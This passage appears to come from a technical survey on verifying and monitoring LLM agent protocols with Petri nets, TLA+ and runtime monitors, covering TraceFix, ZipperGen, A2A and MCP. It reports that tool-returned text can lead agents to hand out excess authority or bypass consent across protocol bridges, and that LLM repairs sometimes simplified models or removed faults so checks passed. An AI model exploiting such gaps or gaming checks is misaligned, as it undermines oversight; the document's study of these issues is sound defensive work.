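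*Enforceable Security Policies Revisited* (Basin, Jugé and colleagues, 2012) separates the actions a monitor can prevent from those it can only observe, such as the tick of a clock. One policy in the paper requires a delivery within three ticks of each request. After three ticks the delivery could still come in time, but if a fourth tick comes first, the policy is violated, and the monitor cannot prevent that tick. But a monitor can enforce a ban on logging in for three ticks after a failure, because it can refuse the login. If a finite automaton can describe a policy, a program can decide in advance whether a monitor could enforce it, although this problem is PSPACE-complete.

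In bargaining, a monitor can therefore enforce a limit of ten counter-offers by rejecting the eleventh, but it can't make an agent answer within an hour.

### Deadlines and default outcomes

A designer who can't force a seller to ship can set a deadline and a default step that another party can take if the seller misses it. In the escrow net, for example, the service can fire *refund* if it hasn't received the goods within three days. The buyer is then guaranteed only to eventually have either the goods or the money. This weaker guarantee depends on the escrow service and its clock, but not on the seller.

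An escrow service has more power than the monitors in Schneider's paper because it can take steps of its own. In *Enforcing Non-safety Security Policies with Program Monitors* (2005), Ligatti, Bauer and Walker study monitors that can hold back an agent's actions and insert new ones. They prove that such monitors can enforce some liveness properties as well as the safety properties that a halting monitor can enforce. As in a database transaction, the monitor holds back a series of actions until the series is complete, then releases all of it. If the monitor holds a payment until the goods arrive and they never do, the payment never goes through.

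A monitor can't hold back or insert some actions. Ligatti and colleagues point out that it can't hold back an email if the agent needs the reply before continuing, and can't insert an action that requires a secret key the monitor doesn't have. So an outside monitor can't sign a payment mandate for the buyer, and no monitor can supply goods that the seller hasn't handed over.

Overlapping transactions can also block a monitor that releases nothing until every open purchase is settled. If new purchases keep opening before earlier ones have closed, the monitor will wait forever, even if every purchase eventually completes. Ligatti and colleagues give the equivalent example of a program that opens and closes several resources. A marketplace can avoid the problem by monitoring each purchase separately, as long as the purchases don't depend on one another.

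A deadline creates a race between settlement and refund. In the escrow net, *settle* and *refund* both need the token in held-cash, so only one can happen and the records will agree. But if the goods are physical, the seller may have posted the parcel an hour before the refund. The protocol then needs another rule, such as requiring the buyer to return the parcel or pay again.

### When blocking causes a stall

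A rejected message leaves the protocol in the same state, and the agent may have nothing else to send. Basin and colleagues note that an attempted violation appears as a deadlock if one models the system and its monitor as processes that must act together.

A monitor can therefore bring back a deadlock that a repair had removed. Suppose a buyer's firm adds a spending limit of $200 to the repaired purchase. The buyer's agent accepts an offer of $199, the seller adds $9 for delivery, and the monitor blocks the payment of $208. The purchase is stuck at {B1, S1}, the same deadlock as in the first purchase net. The original search didn't find this deadlock because the net had no spending limit, so the designer should add the limit to the net as a guard on *pay* and search again. The new search would show that the protocol needs either a way to cancel after accepting or a check of the full price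 before accepting.

Blocking can also leave a task half done. *One Monitor Does Not Fit All* (2026) demonstrates a monitor on an LLM agent that responds to computer security incidents. In one of four runs, the agent made a permitted repair and then tried to send a report that contained a secret. The monitor correctly blocked the report, but this left the repair unreported. A designer who had considered this case could have required an acceptable report before allowing the repair.

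### Repairing a protocol with counterexamples

*TraceFix* (Xia, Li and colleagues, May 2026) checks a protocol before deployment and monitors the agents afterwards. An LLM reads a task description and writes a protocol for the agents that will carry out the task. A model checker then searches the protocol for faults. If it finds one, the LLM uses the counterexample to repair the protocol, and the process repeats until the checker finds no more faults. The finished protocol goes into the agents' prompts, and a monitor watches their messages.

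TraceFix uses the specification language TLA+ and its model checker, TLC, instead of Petri nets, but the search is of the same kind. A state records how far each agent has got in its program, which messages are in each channel, and which agent holds each lock (a lock lets only one agent at a time use a shared resource). TLC explores these states as one builds a reachability graph, following every option an agent has, even those the LLM is unlikely to choose. The main difference from the purchase net is that each channel is a queue that keeps its messages in order. The queues normally had a limit of three messages, and TLC reported any run that would exceed the limit as a fault.

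The checker looked for deadlocks, two agents holding the same lock, locks that nobody released, and messages left unread at the end. The last two faults resemble violations of the soundness requirement that nothing be left over.

Xia and colleagues tested the method on 48 tasks, such as writing a report, building software and running a laboratory, with Claude Opus 4.6 as the protocol designer. Its first attempt was correct for 30 tasks (62.5%). It succeeded at the first attempt on 14 of 16 easy tasks, 12 of 16 medium ones and 4 of 16 hard ones. The other 18 protocols passed after at most four repairs. The largest had 7.7 million states, and each search took less than a minute.

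All nine tasks that used only locks passed immediately, including dining philosophers with seven agents. The designer gave the locks a fixed order, a well-known solution. The failures came from messages, and 20 of the 29 repair attempts dealt with deadlocks. In six of those 20, an agent at the centre of the protocol had finished too early.

One of these involved seven agents writing a survey paper. A data analyst's agent prepared figures for four researchers and stopped after handling one request from each. The reviewer then told one researcher to revise, and the researcher asked for new figures, but the analyst had already finished. The researcher waited for the figures, the reviewer waited for the revised section, and the editor waited for the reviewer. TLC reached this deadlock in 97 steps. A test in which every section passed review the first time would have missed it. In the repaired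 protocol, the analyst keeps accepting requests until each researcher has reported being done.

### Four ways to run the protocol

Xia and colleagues then compared four ways of running the tasks. They used two small OpenAI models, GPT-5 mini and GPT-5 nano, which newer models have since replaced. Each design had 432 runs with each model, or 3,456 in total, and many of the runs included deliberate faults such as failed tool calls. These are the results for GPT-5 mini:

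| Design | What controls the agents | Deadlock or livelock | All objectives met | Average share of objectives met |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| monitored | prompts with the protocol, and a monitor that rejects undeclared messages and lock requests | 8.8% | 81.5% | 89.4% |
| prompt only | the same prompts, without that monitor | 21.1% | 69.7% | 86.2% |
| mediator | a program that handles all locks and messages for the agents | 4.5% | 44.7% | 78.4% |
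| chat only | a shared chat room, with no protocol | 32.6% | 29.3% | 75.0% |

The first two designs differ only in the monitor, so their results are good evidence that it helped. The monitor rejected 1,354 operations in the 432 runs, about three per run, and most of those runs still met every objective. This suggests that an agent can often recover from a rejection.

The mediator had the fewest deadlocks but met all the objectives in fewer than half of its runs. Xia and colleagues explain that the mediator had no way to adapt when a tool failed unexpectedly.

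They also tested how much the model checking itself contributed. For 15 tasks, they ran both a protocol that had failed the check and its repaired version, with the same monitor. Deadlock or livelock occurred in 42 of 135 runs (31.1%) with the failed protocols and 19 of 135 (14.1%) with the repaired ones. The comparison could only include tasks with a failed protocol, and most of those were hard, which probably explains why 14.1% is higher than the 8.8% for all tasks.

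Repairing a protocol can do more than prevent deadlocks. In one software task, the unrepaired protocol let one agent hold the code repository while waiting for the build server, and another hold the build server while waiting for the repository. Neither version deadlocked in nine runs. But with two injected faults, the unrepaired version met 70.8% of its objectives and the repaired version met all of them.

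### Why the deadlocks did not disappear

TLC had found no deadlock in the repaired protocols, yet some runs still got stuck. The search covered only agents that take their steps in the stated order, and the real agents didn't always do so. The prompts gave the order, but the monitor didn't enforce it. The monitor checked only that each message used a declared channel and label, and that each lock request named a declared lock. In the repaired purchase, a monitor like this would let the seller ship before receiving payment, because the seller is allowed to use the goods channel.

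Xia and colleagues suggest that the monitor could also track each agent's position in its program, which would make it similar to a monitor that stores the marking of a net. The rate would still not fall to zero, because an agent could stop.

The 14.1% also includes livelocks, which the search did not try to exclude. Xia and colleagues left liveness unchecked because many valid protocols contain loops with no fixed end. For example, a reviewer may keep rejecting a draft. That is a good reason not to require guaranteed termination (AF done), which would reject such a protocol. The weaker AG EF done requires only that finishing always remains possible, so it would accept this protocol and still catch a loop with no way out. TLA+ formulas, like LTL formulas, describe single runs, so they can't express AG EF done directly. A designer would need another tool or a separate search of the state graph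 to check it.

### Generating each agent's program

A designer can also prevent the LLM from controlling the order of steps. In ZipperGen, the software that Bollig and colleagues released with their coordination language, the designer writes one global workflow, which ZipperGen splits into a local program for each agent. The local program controls when the agent sends messages and when it waits. The LLM only supplies the values the program requests, so it can return a bad answer but can't send a message out of turn.

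The difficult part of the split is telling each agent which branch another agent has chosen. In one example, a planner writes a plan and decides whether the plan needs a review. If it does, the planner sends it to a reviewer, which sends a critique to an orchestrator. In either case, the planner also sends the plan to an executor, which carries it out and sends the result to the orchestrator. The orchestrator then writes a summary.

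Suppose the orchestrator has received a result but no critique. Either nobody is reviewing the plan, or the reviewer is slower than the executor. The orchestrator's messages so far are the same in both cases, so any rule based on them alone will sometimes fail.

| Orchestrator's rule | Review requested, result arrives first | No review requested |
|---|---|---|
| finish when a result arrives | the critique stays unread | works |
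| wait for both a result and a critique | works | waits forever |
| wait for the planner's decision, then for the right messages | works | works |

The third rule requires a message that isn't in the designer's workflow. As in the coin-tossing example, ZipperGen adds the message automatically, and the planner uses it to tell the orchestrator which branch it chose. Such control messages carry a special tag so that agents can't mistake them for ordinary messages.

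The hard case in the Lean proof of deadlock-freedom arises when some agents have moved on to the next part of the workflow while others are still in the previous part. Bollig and colleagues prove that the slower agents can always finish the previous part in a way that fits what the faster ones have already done.

The proof assumes that every loop eventually ends. Bollig and colleagues don't cover model calls that never return, and they leave timeouts to future work. Late messages make timeouts harder to add. If the orchestrator gives up on a critique after an hour and the critique then arrives, the workflow needs a rule for handling it, or the critique will again go unread.

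Another limitation, more important for trade, is that every party has to run the program ZipperGen generated for it. This is realistic within one firm but not for a buyer and seller who build their own agents. Bollig and colleagues suggest deriving monitors from the global workflow, which could help, but they haven't done so yet.

### Checking negotiation messages

Monitoring messages is more practical when the agents belong to separate firms. Many firms already use Agent2Agent (A2A), a standard Google announced in 2025 for agents that delegate tasks to one another. A2A specifies how agents find each other and exchange messages but has no rules for bargaining.

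Albayaydh and Zhao (2026), in *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?*, added protocol rules and a program that checks each message against them before delivery. For example, an offer must have the next turn number, and no agent may change the deadline, which is also a turn number. These rules are all safety properties that the program can check from the messages so far. If a message breaks a strict rule, the program returns it to the sender with an error. If a message is legal but looks like a mistake, such as an offer worse for its sender than the previous one, the program adds a note and forwards it.

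They tested this on a negotiation over 100 units each of two goods, A and B. One agent valued A at two points per unit and B at one, and the other had the opposite values. An even split earns the two agents 300 points in total, while giving each agent all of its preferred good earns them 400. Two small Llama models each bargained 30 times under three conditions. The table gives the average share of the 400 points in talks that ended in agreement, with the standard deviation in brackets.

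| Condition | Llama 3.1 8B: agreements | Llama 3.1 8B: share of points | Llama 4 Scout: agreements | Llama 4 Scout: share of points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| free conversation | 90% | 75% (10) | 93% | 76% (9) |
| fixed message format, no checks | 100% | 76% (15) | 100% | 84% (7) |
| fixed message format with checks | 100% | 78% (8) | 100% | 83% (6) |

The message format already brought the rate of agreement to 100%, so the checks could not raise it further. The improvement from the format is also smaller than it looks, because Albayaydh and Zhao read the three failed conversations of Llama 3.1 8B and found that two had ended in agreement, in wording their software didn't recognise.

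Albayaydh and Zhao conclude that the checks made both models' results more consistent. The evidence is reasonable for the smaller model, where the standard deviation fell by almost half, but the change for Llama 4 Scout was so small that it could easily be due to chance. They also tried a task in which three agents had to agree on how to divide five jobs, but only one of 24 attempts succeeded, and they ran out of computing quota before they could test the checks. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about negotiations among more than two parties.

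In the same study's auctions, agents could send legal messages without bidding truthfully. The rules made it best for each agent to bid what the item was worth to it. The right bidder won all 30 auctions with each model, but the winning bid was truthful in all 30 with Llama 4 Scout and in only one with Llama 3.1 8B. The program could check that a bid had the right form but not that it was truthful, because it had no access to the bidder's true valuation.

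### Nets that run alongside agents or direct them

A net can also keep a live record of many conversations at once. *Assuring Agent Interaction through Run-time Monitoring and Control* (Aldahash, 2023) presents a coloured net in which each place stands for an agent and each token for a message. A new agent only needs a new place, so agents can join while the system is running. The same net can cover several protocols.

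A supervising program reads the marking and looks for five problems: a conversation that takes too long, a lost message, a delayed message, a request to an agent that is still busy with another, and an agent that has shut down during a conversation. When it finds one, it takes corrective action. A monitor that only blocks messages would miss most of these problems, because they involve something that hasn't happened. Aldahash tested the system on a cooperative treasure hunt and a competitive auction, and reports that it reduced the harm from these problems in both.

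In that system the net tracks the agents' actions, but other designs use it to coordinate them. The coordinating program fires an enabled transition and only then asks an agent to do the corresponding work, perhaps by calling an LLM to summarise a document or choose between two offers. When the agent answers, the program puts tokens in the output places. If agents can act only through the coordinator, they can't take steps out of order, and the net that the designer searched is the one that controls the system.

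This arrangement saves model calls, since ordinary code can decide whose turn it is. But the coordinator is a single point of failure, and competing firms would have to agree on who runs it. The coordinator also has no transition to fire if a tool fails in a way the net doesn't include, which is how the mediator in the TraceFix experiment failed.

### How strict to be

In that experiment, replacing the monitor with the mediator reduced the share of runs that ended in deadlock or livelock by 4.3 percentage points, and the share that met all their objectives by 36.8 points. That is between eight and nine fewer fully completed runs for each stuck run avoided. Neither design allowed any lock violations, so the mediator wasn't safer in that respect. It would be the better choice only if a stuck run were far worse than an ordinary unfinished one.

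The result might be different with other agents. When Xia and colleagues switched to the weaker GPT-5 nano, average completion fell by about 15 points in the monitored and mediated designs and by 30 to 36 points in the other two, and the mediated design overtook the prompt-only one. Strict control therefore helped more when the agents were less capable. Stronger agents may need less of it to finish a task, but a stronger agent that works for the other side can still stop once it has been paid.

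A designer can vary how strictly the monitor enforces different parts of the protocol. A payment is hard to reverse, so the monitor should check its exact position in the protocol, its amount and its recipient. A question about delivery times does little harm if it comes out of sequence, and blocking it may stop an agent from solving a problem. An order that the buyer can still cancel falls between these two cases and might need only a warning.

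The experiment also tested only one mediator, whose main weakness was a lack of options after a failure. A net can include those options. Each call to a tool or a model can have three transitions, for success, failure and timeout, and the last two can lead to a retry, a handoff to a human or a cancellation. Each addition creates new markings, so the designer has to search the net again.

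## Whether the model matches the system

A search covers only the steps the designer put in the net. If the deployed protocol can lose a message or send a payment twice but the net doesn't model these failures, a proof about the net doesn't cover them.

### What a faithful net needs

A net is faithful if it has a counterpart for every behaviour of the deployed protocol that matters to the property being checked. The purchase net leaves out the colour of the shoes, which can't make the parties get stuck. It also leaves out the price, so nobody can use it to prove that the buyer pays the right amount.

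To make this precise, let h be a rule that translates each state of the real system into a marking. For example, h turns "the buyer's agent has accepted but not yet paid" into a token in B1. A proof that no forbidden marking is reachable carries over to the real system under three conditions:

- h translates the system's starting state into M0.
- Whenever the system can go from state s to state s′, the net can go from h(s) to h(s′) in zero or more firings.
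- h translates every forbidden state of the system into a forbidden marking.

This holds because, at each step of a real run, the net can reach the translation of the current state. If a run ended in a forbidden state, the net would have a reachable forbidden marking, which the search has ruled out. For freedom from deadlock, the last condition means that wherever the real purchase is stuck, the net must be deadlocked too.

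Conformance is part of the condition about steps, which also covers networks, clocks, databases and everything else that can change the state of a purchase.

### What models leave out

Some designers list what their models leave out, as Billington and Gupta did when they omitted deadlines and lost messages from their model of the Contract Net. Each omission below hides a fault in the repaired purchase.

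| Left out | What can happen | Where the real purchase ends up |
|---|---|---|
| message contents | the seller raises the price while the acceptance is in transit, then refuses the old amount | {B2, pay, S1}, where the net still allows *ship* |
| deadlines | the offer expires and the seller closes the file, then the buyer accepts and pays | {B2, acc, pay, Send} |
| lost messages | the acceptance disappears and the buyer pays | {B2, pay, S0} |
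| retries | the buyer's software gets no reply and sends the payment again | {Bend, Send, pay}, with a second payment left over |
| free text | the buyer writes "yes, if it comes by Friday", and the seller's software records an acceptance | {B0, S1}, where the seller waits for money and the buyer for an answer about Friday |

A designer can add the deadline with one transition, *expire*, which moves the seller's token from S0 to Send. The search then finds four new markings, two of them dead. In one, the buyer has paid for an expired offer. In the other, a rejection stays unread, which is harmless but makes the net unsound.

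Retries are easy to forget because developers often leave them to a software library. In *A2A v1.0*, a guide for developers, Ghumare (2026) points out that a call in A2A, the standard for delegating tasks between agents, normally doesn't return until the task finishes or needs something from the client. A long task can therefore time out at a gateway between the two agents. If the client then resends its request, the other agent may start a second task. Ghumare also tells developers to assume that notifications about a task may arrive more than once. A net that models each notification as a single token, read once, leaves out the repeat notifications expected under the standard.

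When a message contains free text, its type may not determine its meaning. Kang and Diponegoro (2026), in *Governance Gaps in Agent Interoperability Protocols*, observe that current protocols can carry votes and challenges between agents only as content that the protocols don't interpret. A net of A2A messages would represent votes for and against a purchase with identical tokens.

### Two purchases and one budget

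A model can also be too narrow, covering one purchase when the real agent makes several. Suppose a buyer's agent carries out two copies of the repaired purchase, each with a different seller. Each copy is sound. If nothing connects them, the two together have 8 × 8 = 64 markings, and the only dead one is where both have finished.

Now suppose that both purchases draw on one account. A new place, *budget*, starts with one token, which stands for enough money for one purchase. Each copy's *pay* transition takes a token from *budget* as well as from B1. The following run then leads to a deadlock:

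1. The buyer accepts both offers, and both sellers read the acceptances. Each copy is at {B1, S1}.
2. The buyer pays the first seller, which empties *budget*.
3. The first seller ships and the buyer receives the goods.
4. The second copy is still at {B1, S1}. The buyer can't pay, and the seller won't ship without payment.

The designer can prevent this by having *accept*, rather than *pay*, take the budget token. A buyer who has accepted one offer can then only reject the other.

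| Version | Markings | Intended ends | Deadlocks |
|---|---|---|---|
| separate accounts | 64 | 1 | 0 |
| shared budget, token taken at payment | 64 | 2 | 2 |
| shared budget, token taken at acceptance | 44 | 2 | 0 |

The shared-budget versions have two intended end states because the token is still there if the buyer rejects both offers. The two deadlocks differ only in which seller receives the money.

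Checking each purchase on its own can't reveal this deadlock, because each one works when no other purchase is using the money. The shortcut of searching separate purchases one after another is no longer reliable either. An agent that makes several purchases under one AP2 mandate with a total limit could deadlock in the same way.

Payment in instalments makes the fault more expensive. If the budget holds two tokens and each purchase needs one for a deposit and one for the balance, the agent can pay two deposits and have nothing left for either balance, so it spends all its money and receives nothing. Taking both tokens at acceptance prevents this too, but it ties up the money for longer, and the agent may have to reject a good second offer while it waits for a slow first seller to ship. If the designer also lets the buyer cancel an accepted order, the cancellation has to put the tokens back.

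### Protocols joined by a bridge

The same difficulty arises when an agent uses several protocols. An agent that receives a task through A2A may carry it out with the Model Context Protocol (MCP), Anthropic's standard for connecting agents to tools and data. A model of either protocol alone leaves out the bridge, the software that passes information between the two.

Zheng and Zhang (2026), in *AgentRFC*, modelled MCP, A2A and three other agent protocols, both separately and in combination. Their method, published in March, tries to make each part of a model traceable to its source:

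1. Collect a protocol's documents and rank them, with the binding text above diagrams and sample code.
2. Extract every clause that affects behaviour, and record whether it is compulsory, recommended or optional. MCP yielded 37 clauses from eight documents.
3. Turn the clauses into a structured list of actions. A label on each action shows whether it comes from the protocol, from the environment (such as an expiring login) or from an attacker.
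4. Compile the list into TLA+ and search the states for violations of security rules.
5. Replay each counterexample on real software to see whether the fault occurs there too.

The last step directly tests whether the model matches the real software. If the two behave differently, Zheng and Zhang can trace the difference and label it as a weak specification, software that breaks a good specification, a faulty assumption in the model, or text too ambiguous to settle the question. By including a label for faulty assumptions, they acknowledge that a counterexample may be a fault in the model, which is unusual and useful.

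For the combinations, they built five models and checked 21 rules in total. The search found violations of 20. In general terms, the violations were of these kinds:

- Text returned by a tool in one protocol leads an agent to hand out more authority than it should in another.
- A server passes a user's credentials on to a further server.
- A sensitive action avoids a request for consent by going through a protocol that has none.
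- The bridge acts without leaving a record in either protocol's log.
- Authority grows as a task crosses from one organisation's agents to another's.

Zheng and Zhang stress that checking the protocols individually would have found none of the 20. That is partly true by definition, since most of these rules concern what happens across the bridge, just as the budget deadlock involves a place that neither purchase net contains. The more substantial finding is that no protocol they studied has security rules for bridges, so bridge developers have none to follow.

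In Zheng and Zhang's models, 20 of the 21 rules failed, but that is not a failure rate for deployed systems. Some of the rules are Zheng and Zhang's own requirements and not part of the protocols. The models also include an attacker and a bridge with no safeguards of its own, where a company might well have added some. Zheng and Zhang ran 42 tests on real software, but they have withheld the detailed runs for the combined models until the disclosure process ends. The models had only two or three agents, so the one rule that held might fail with more.

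### The task states of A2A

A2A is convenient for testing whether a model matches the system because its specification lists the states a task can be in. According to Ghumare, version 1.0, which the project froze in March 2026, has nine states, one of which is a placeholder. The table compares the other eight with a model that generalises A2A and MCP, from *Formalizing the Safety, Security, and Functional Properties of Agentic AI Systems* (Allegrini, Shreekumar and Celik, 2025).

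| A2A state | Kind | Nearest state in the model |
|---|---|---|
| submitted | active | dispatching |
| working | active | in progress |
| input required | interrupted | none |
| authentication required | interrupted | none |
| completed | terminal | completed |
| failed | terminal | error |
| canceled | terminal | canceled |
| rejected | terminal | none |

The model also has states that A2A lacks, for tasks that are waiting for other tasks, about to be retried or on their way to a substitute agent. Allegrini and colleagues give 14 properties for it, most of them written in CTL. (In these formulas AX means "in every next state".) Three of them show how much depends on the match:

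- AG(canceled ⇒ AX canceled): a cancelled task stays cancelled.
- AG(dispatching ⇒ AF in progress): every task sent to another agent eventually gets under way.
- AG(created ⇒ AF(completed ∨ error ∨ canceled)): every task eventually ends.

The first fits A2A well. Sending a message to a finished task, or trying to cancel it, produces an error. This also resolves the crossing problem from the withdrawal net. If a client cancels just as the agent completes the task, the agent's record determines the outcome, and the client learns from the error that the cancellation failed.

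The second doesn't hold in A2A, because the other agent may refuse. Google Cloud's *REST Resource* for agent tasks notes that an agent can reject a task when the client first submits it. A2A Project's *Life of a Task* explains that an agent can also answer with a plain message and create no task. In both cases, a client that waits for a task to start would wait forever.

The third property fails if the agent asks for information and the client never supplies it. It can also fail when the client always answers, because the agent could keep asking, creating the same kind of loop as endless counter-offers. The weaker AG EF form still holds as long as either side can end the task.

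A designer who matched states by name would also be wrong about failure. A failed task can be retried in the model, whereas in A2A failure is final and the client has to start a new task. A retry sent to the old task would complete the work in the net, but the real agent would return an error.

None of this makes the properties wrong for the system Allegrini and colleagues describe. They define a general framework and leave deriving models from actual code to future work. But if a firm proved all 14 properties for the model and then deployed A2A, some of them would not hold for its system.

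A model of A2A needs to specify the protocol version. Under version 0.3, servers tolerated replies that mixed a plain message with task updates, but version 1.0 treats them as errors. Ghumare classifies "authentication required" as an interrupted state, while the Google Cloud page describes it as neither interrupted nor terminal. Kang and Diponegoro say that extensions to version 1.0.1 can introduce new sets of states.

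A company's own software can depart from the standard as well. Corti's *Task lifecycle* describes an A2A service in which one interface reports both "rejected" and "authentication required" as "failed". A client of that interface might give up on a task that only needed a login, and a net built from the A2A specification would not contain that run.

### Models written by an LLM

Keeping a model up to date takes work, and few people who build agents can write a Petri net, but an LLM can write one for them. *CIR+CVN* (Zhang and Liu, 2026) tested this in April on small programs whose parts run in parallel and share locks, messages and variables.

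In their method, an LLM reads a description in ordinary language and writes a structured model of what the parts share and the order in which they act. One program checks the model against 61 rules of form, and another translates it into a Petri net with variables. A search then checks for deadlocks and lost signals, and the LLM uses any counterexample to repair its model, as in TraceFix.

The largest net in the nine examples had only 218 states, and each search took at most 20 milliseconds. These figures matter less than whether the LLMs' models captured what the descriptions specified. Six of the descriptions contained a deliberate fault, which a faithful model had to reproduce.

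| LLM | Valid models | Models with the specified fault |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 6 | 6 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 6 | 6 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 6 | 6 |
| Qwen 3.5 | 6 | 5 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 5 | 3 |

In the three failures, the LLM had the parts take their locks in a consistent order, which removed the fault. Zhang and Liu call this harmless because the resulting model is already correct. That is reasonable when the program will be written from the model. But if the model is supposed to describe a protocol already in use, this is a serious error, because the search finds no fault in the model while the real protocol can still deadlock.

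Zhang and Liu say their proof reaches only as far as the generated model, where they place the "trust boundary". The LLM writes the program from the same description as the model, and the compiler checks the program for certain errors, but nothing proves that the program matches the model.

They also guard against repairs that remove a fault by removing the behaviour around it. For example, an LLM could fix the deadlock in the first purchase net by deleting *accept* and everything that follows from it. Only *reject* and *hear-reject* would remain, and the net would be sound, but no sale could ever take place. The usual checks would miss this because they look for dead transitions only among those still in the net.

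The remedy is to list goals and check that each one remains reachable. For the purchase, one goal would be a marking in which the buyer has the goods and the seller has the money. In Zhang and Liu's experiments, this check rejected two repairs that had passed every other check. In one, Qwen had moved a signal into a branch that could never run, so the part waiting for the signal could never finish. The other example is less convincing because Zhang and Liu describe both parts as blocked, which is a deadlock by their own definition.

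A goal check requires only that success be possible, so it won't catch a repair that makes success rare. If the LLM also writes the goals, the same misreading of the description can appear in the model, the goals and the program, and all the checks will pass. A person who knows what the protocol is for should therefore write the goals or at least read them.

### Leaving the search to a solver

An LLM that can write a model might seem able to analyse it too, but unaided answers are much less reliable than a search. PetriBench's overall scores also hide large differences between questions. These are the results on hard nets at each model's highest effort setting:

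| Model | Can tokens pile up without limit? | Can the net deadlock? | How many markings within k steps? |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 69.0% | 92.0% | 86.2% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 54.5% | 82.5% | 72.2% |
| Grok 4.6 | 50.5% | 62.0% | 27.0% |
| guessing | 50% | 50% | about 0% |

The overall score weights four categories equally, so GPT-5.6 Sol must have averaged about 72% on the two missing from the table, transition liveness and the fewest steps to a goal.

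When the models counted markings wrongly, they tended to count too few, and a missed marking may be the one with the fault. More reasoning reduced mistakes in searching and in drawing conclusions, but did little to reduce basic errors such as misreading an arrow or firing a transition that wasn't enabled.

A long explanation is no evidence that the answer is right. Koussios and colleagues switched off GPT-5.6 Sol's internal reasoning and asked it to write out its steps instead. The model sometimes wrote derivations as long as before but scored about 26%, close to guessing. A designer can avoid all these errors by running an exact solver such as TINA.

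### Repairs that shrink the search

Changing a model so that an exact solver can finish checking it can make the model match the system less closely. In the TraceFix experiments, 5 of the 29 repair attempts were made because the search ran out of time, not because it found a fault. All five involved hard tasks with retries and many branches. The LLM lowered the limit on queues or simplified the retries in the model, while the agents' real tasks kept the full retries.

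Lowering the queue limit is safe in itself because the checker treats any overrun as a fault, but simplifying the retries can hide faults because it removes runs that can happen in the real system. Suppose a worker may resend a failed result up to three times, but the model allows only one repeat. A coordinator that reads two messages and then stops will pass the search. In the real task, a third message would go unread, and the worker may wait forever for an answer.

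Xia and colleagues call this semantic drift, and their results suggest that it occurred. On tasks where the checker had found a deadlock, the repaired protocols did clearly better than the failed ones. Of the tasks where the search had timed out, one showed no improvement and another only a moderate improvement. Two tasks are little evidence, but they fit the possibility that some repairs made the model easier to search without improving the protocol.

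A goal check might miss this because the simplified protocol can still succeed. The designer can record every simplification and test the omitted behaviour separately, for example by making a tool fail three times in a row. It may be easier to change the system to fit the model. If the search can handle only one repeat, the agents' software can stop after one and report the failure to a person, as long as the net includes that step too.
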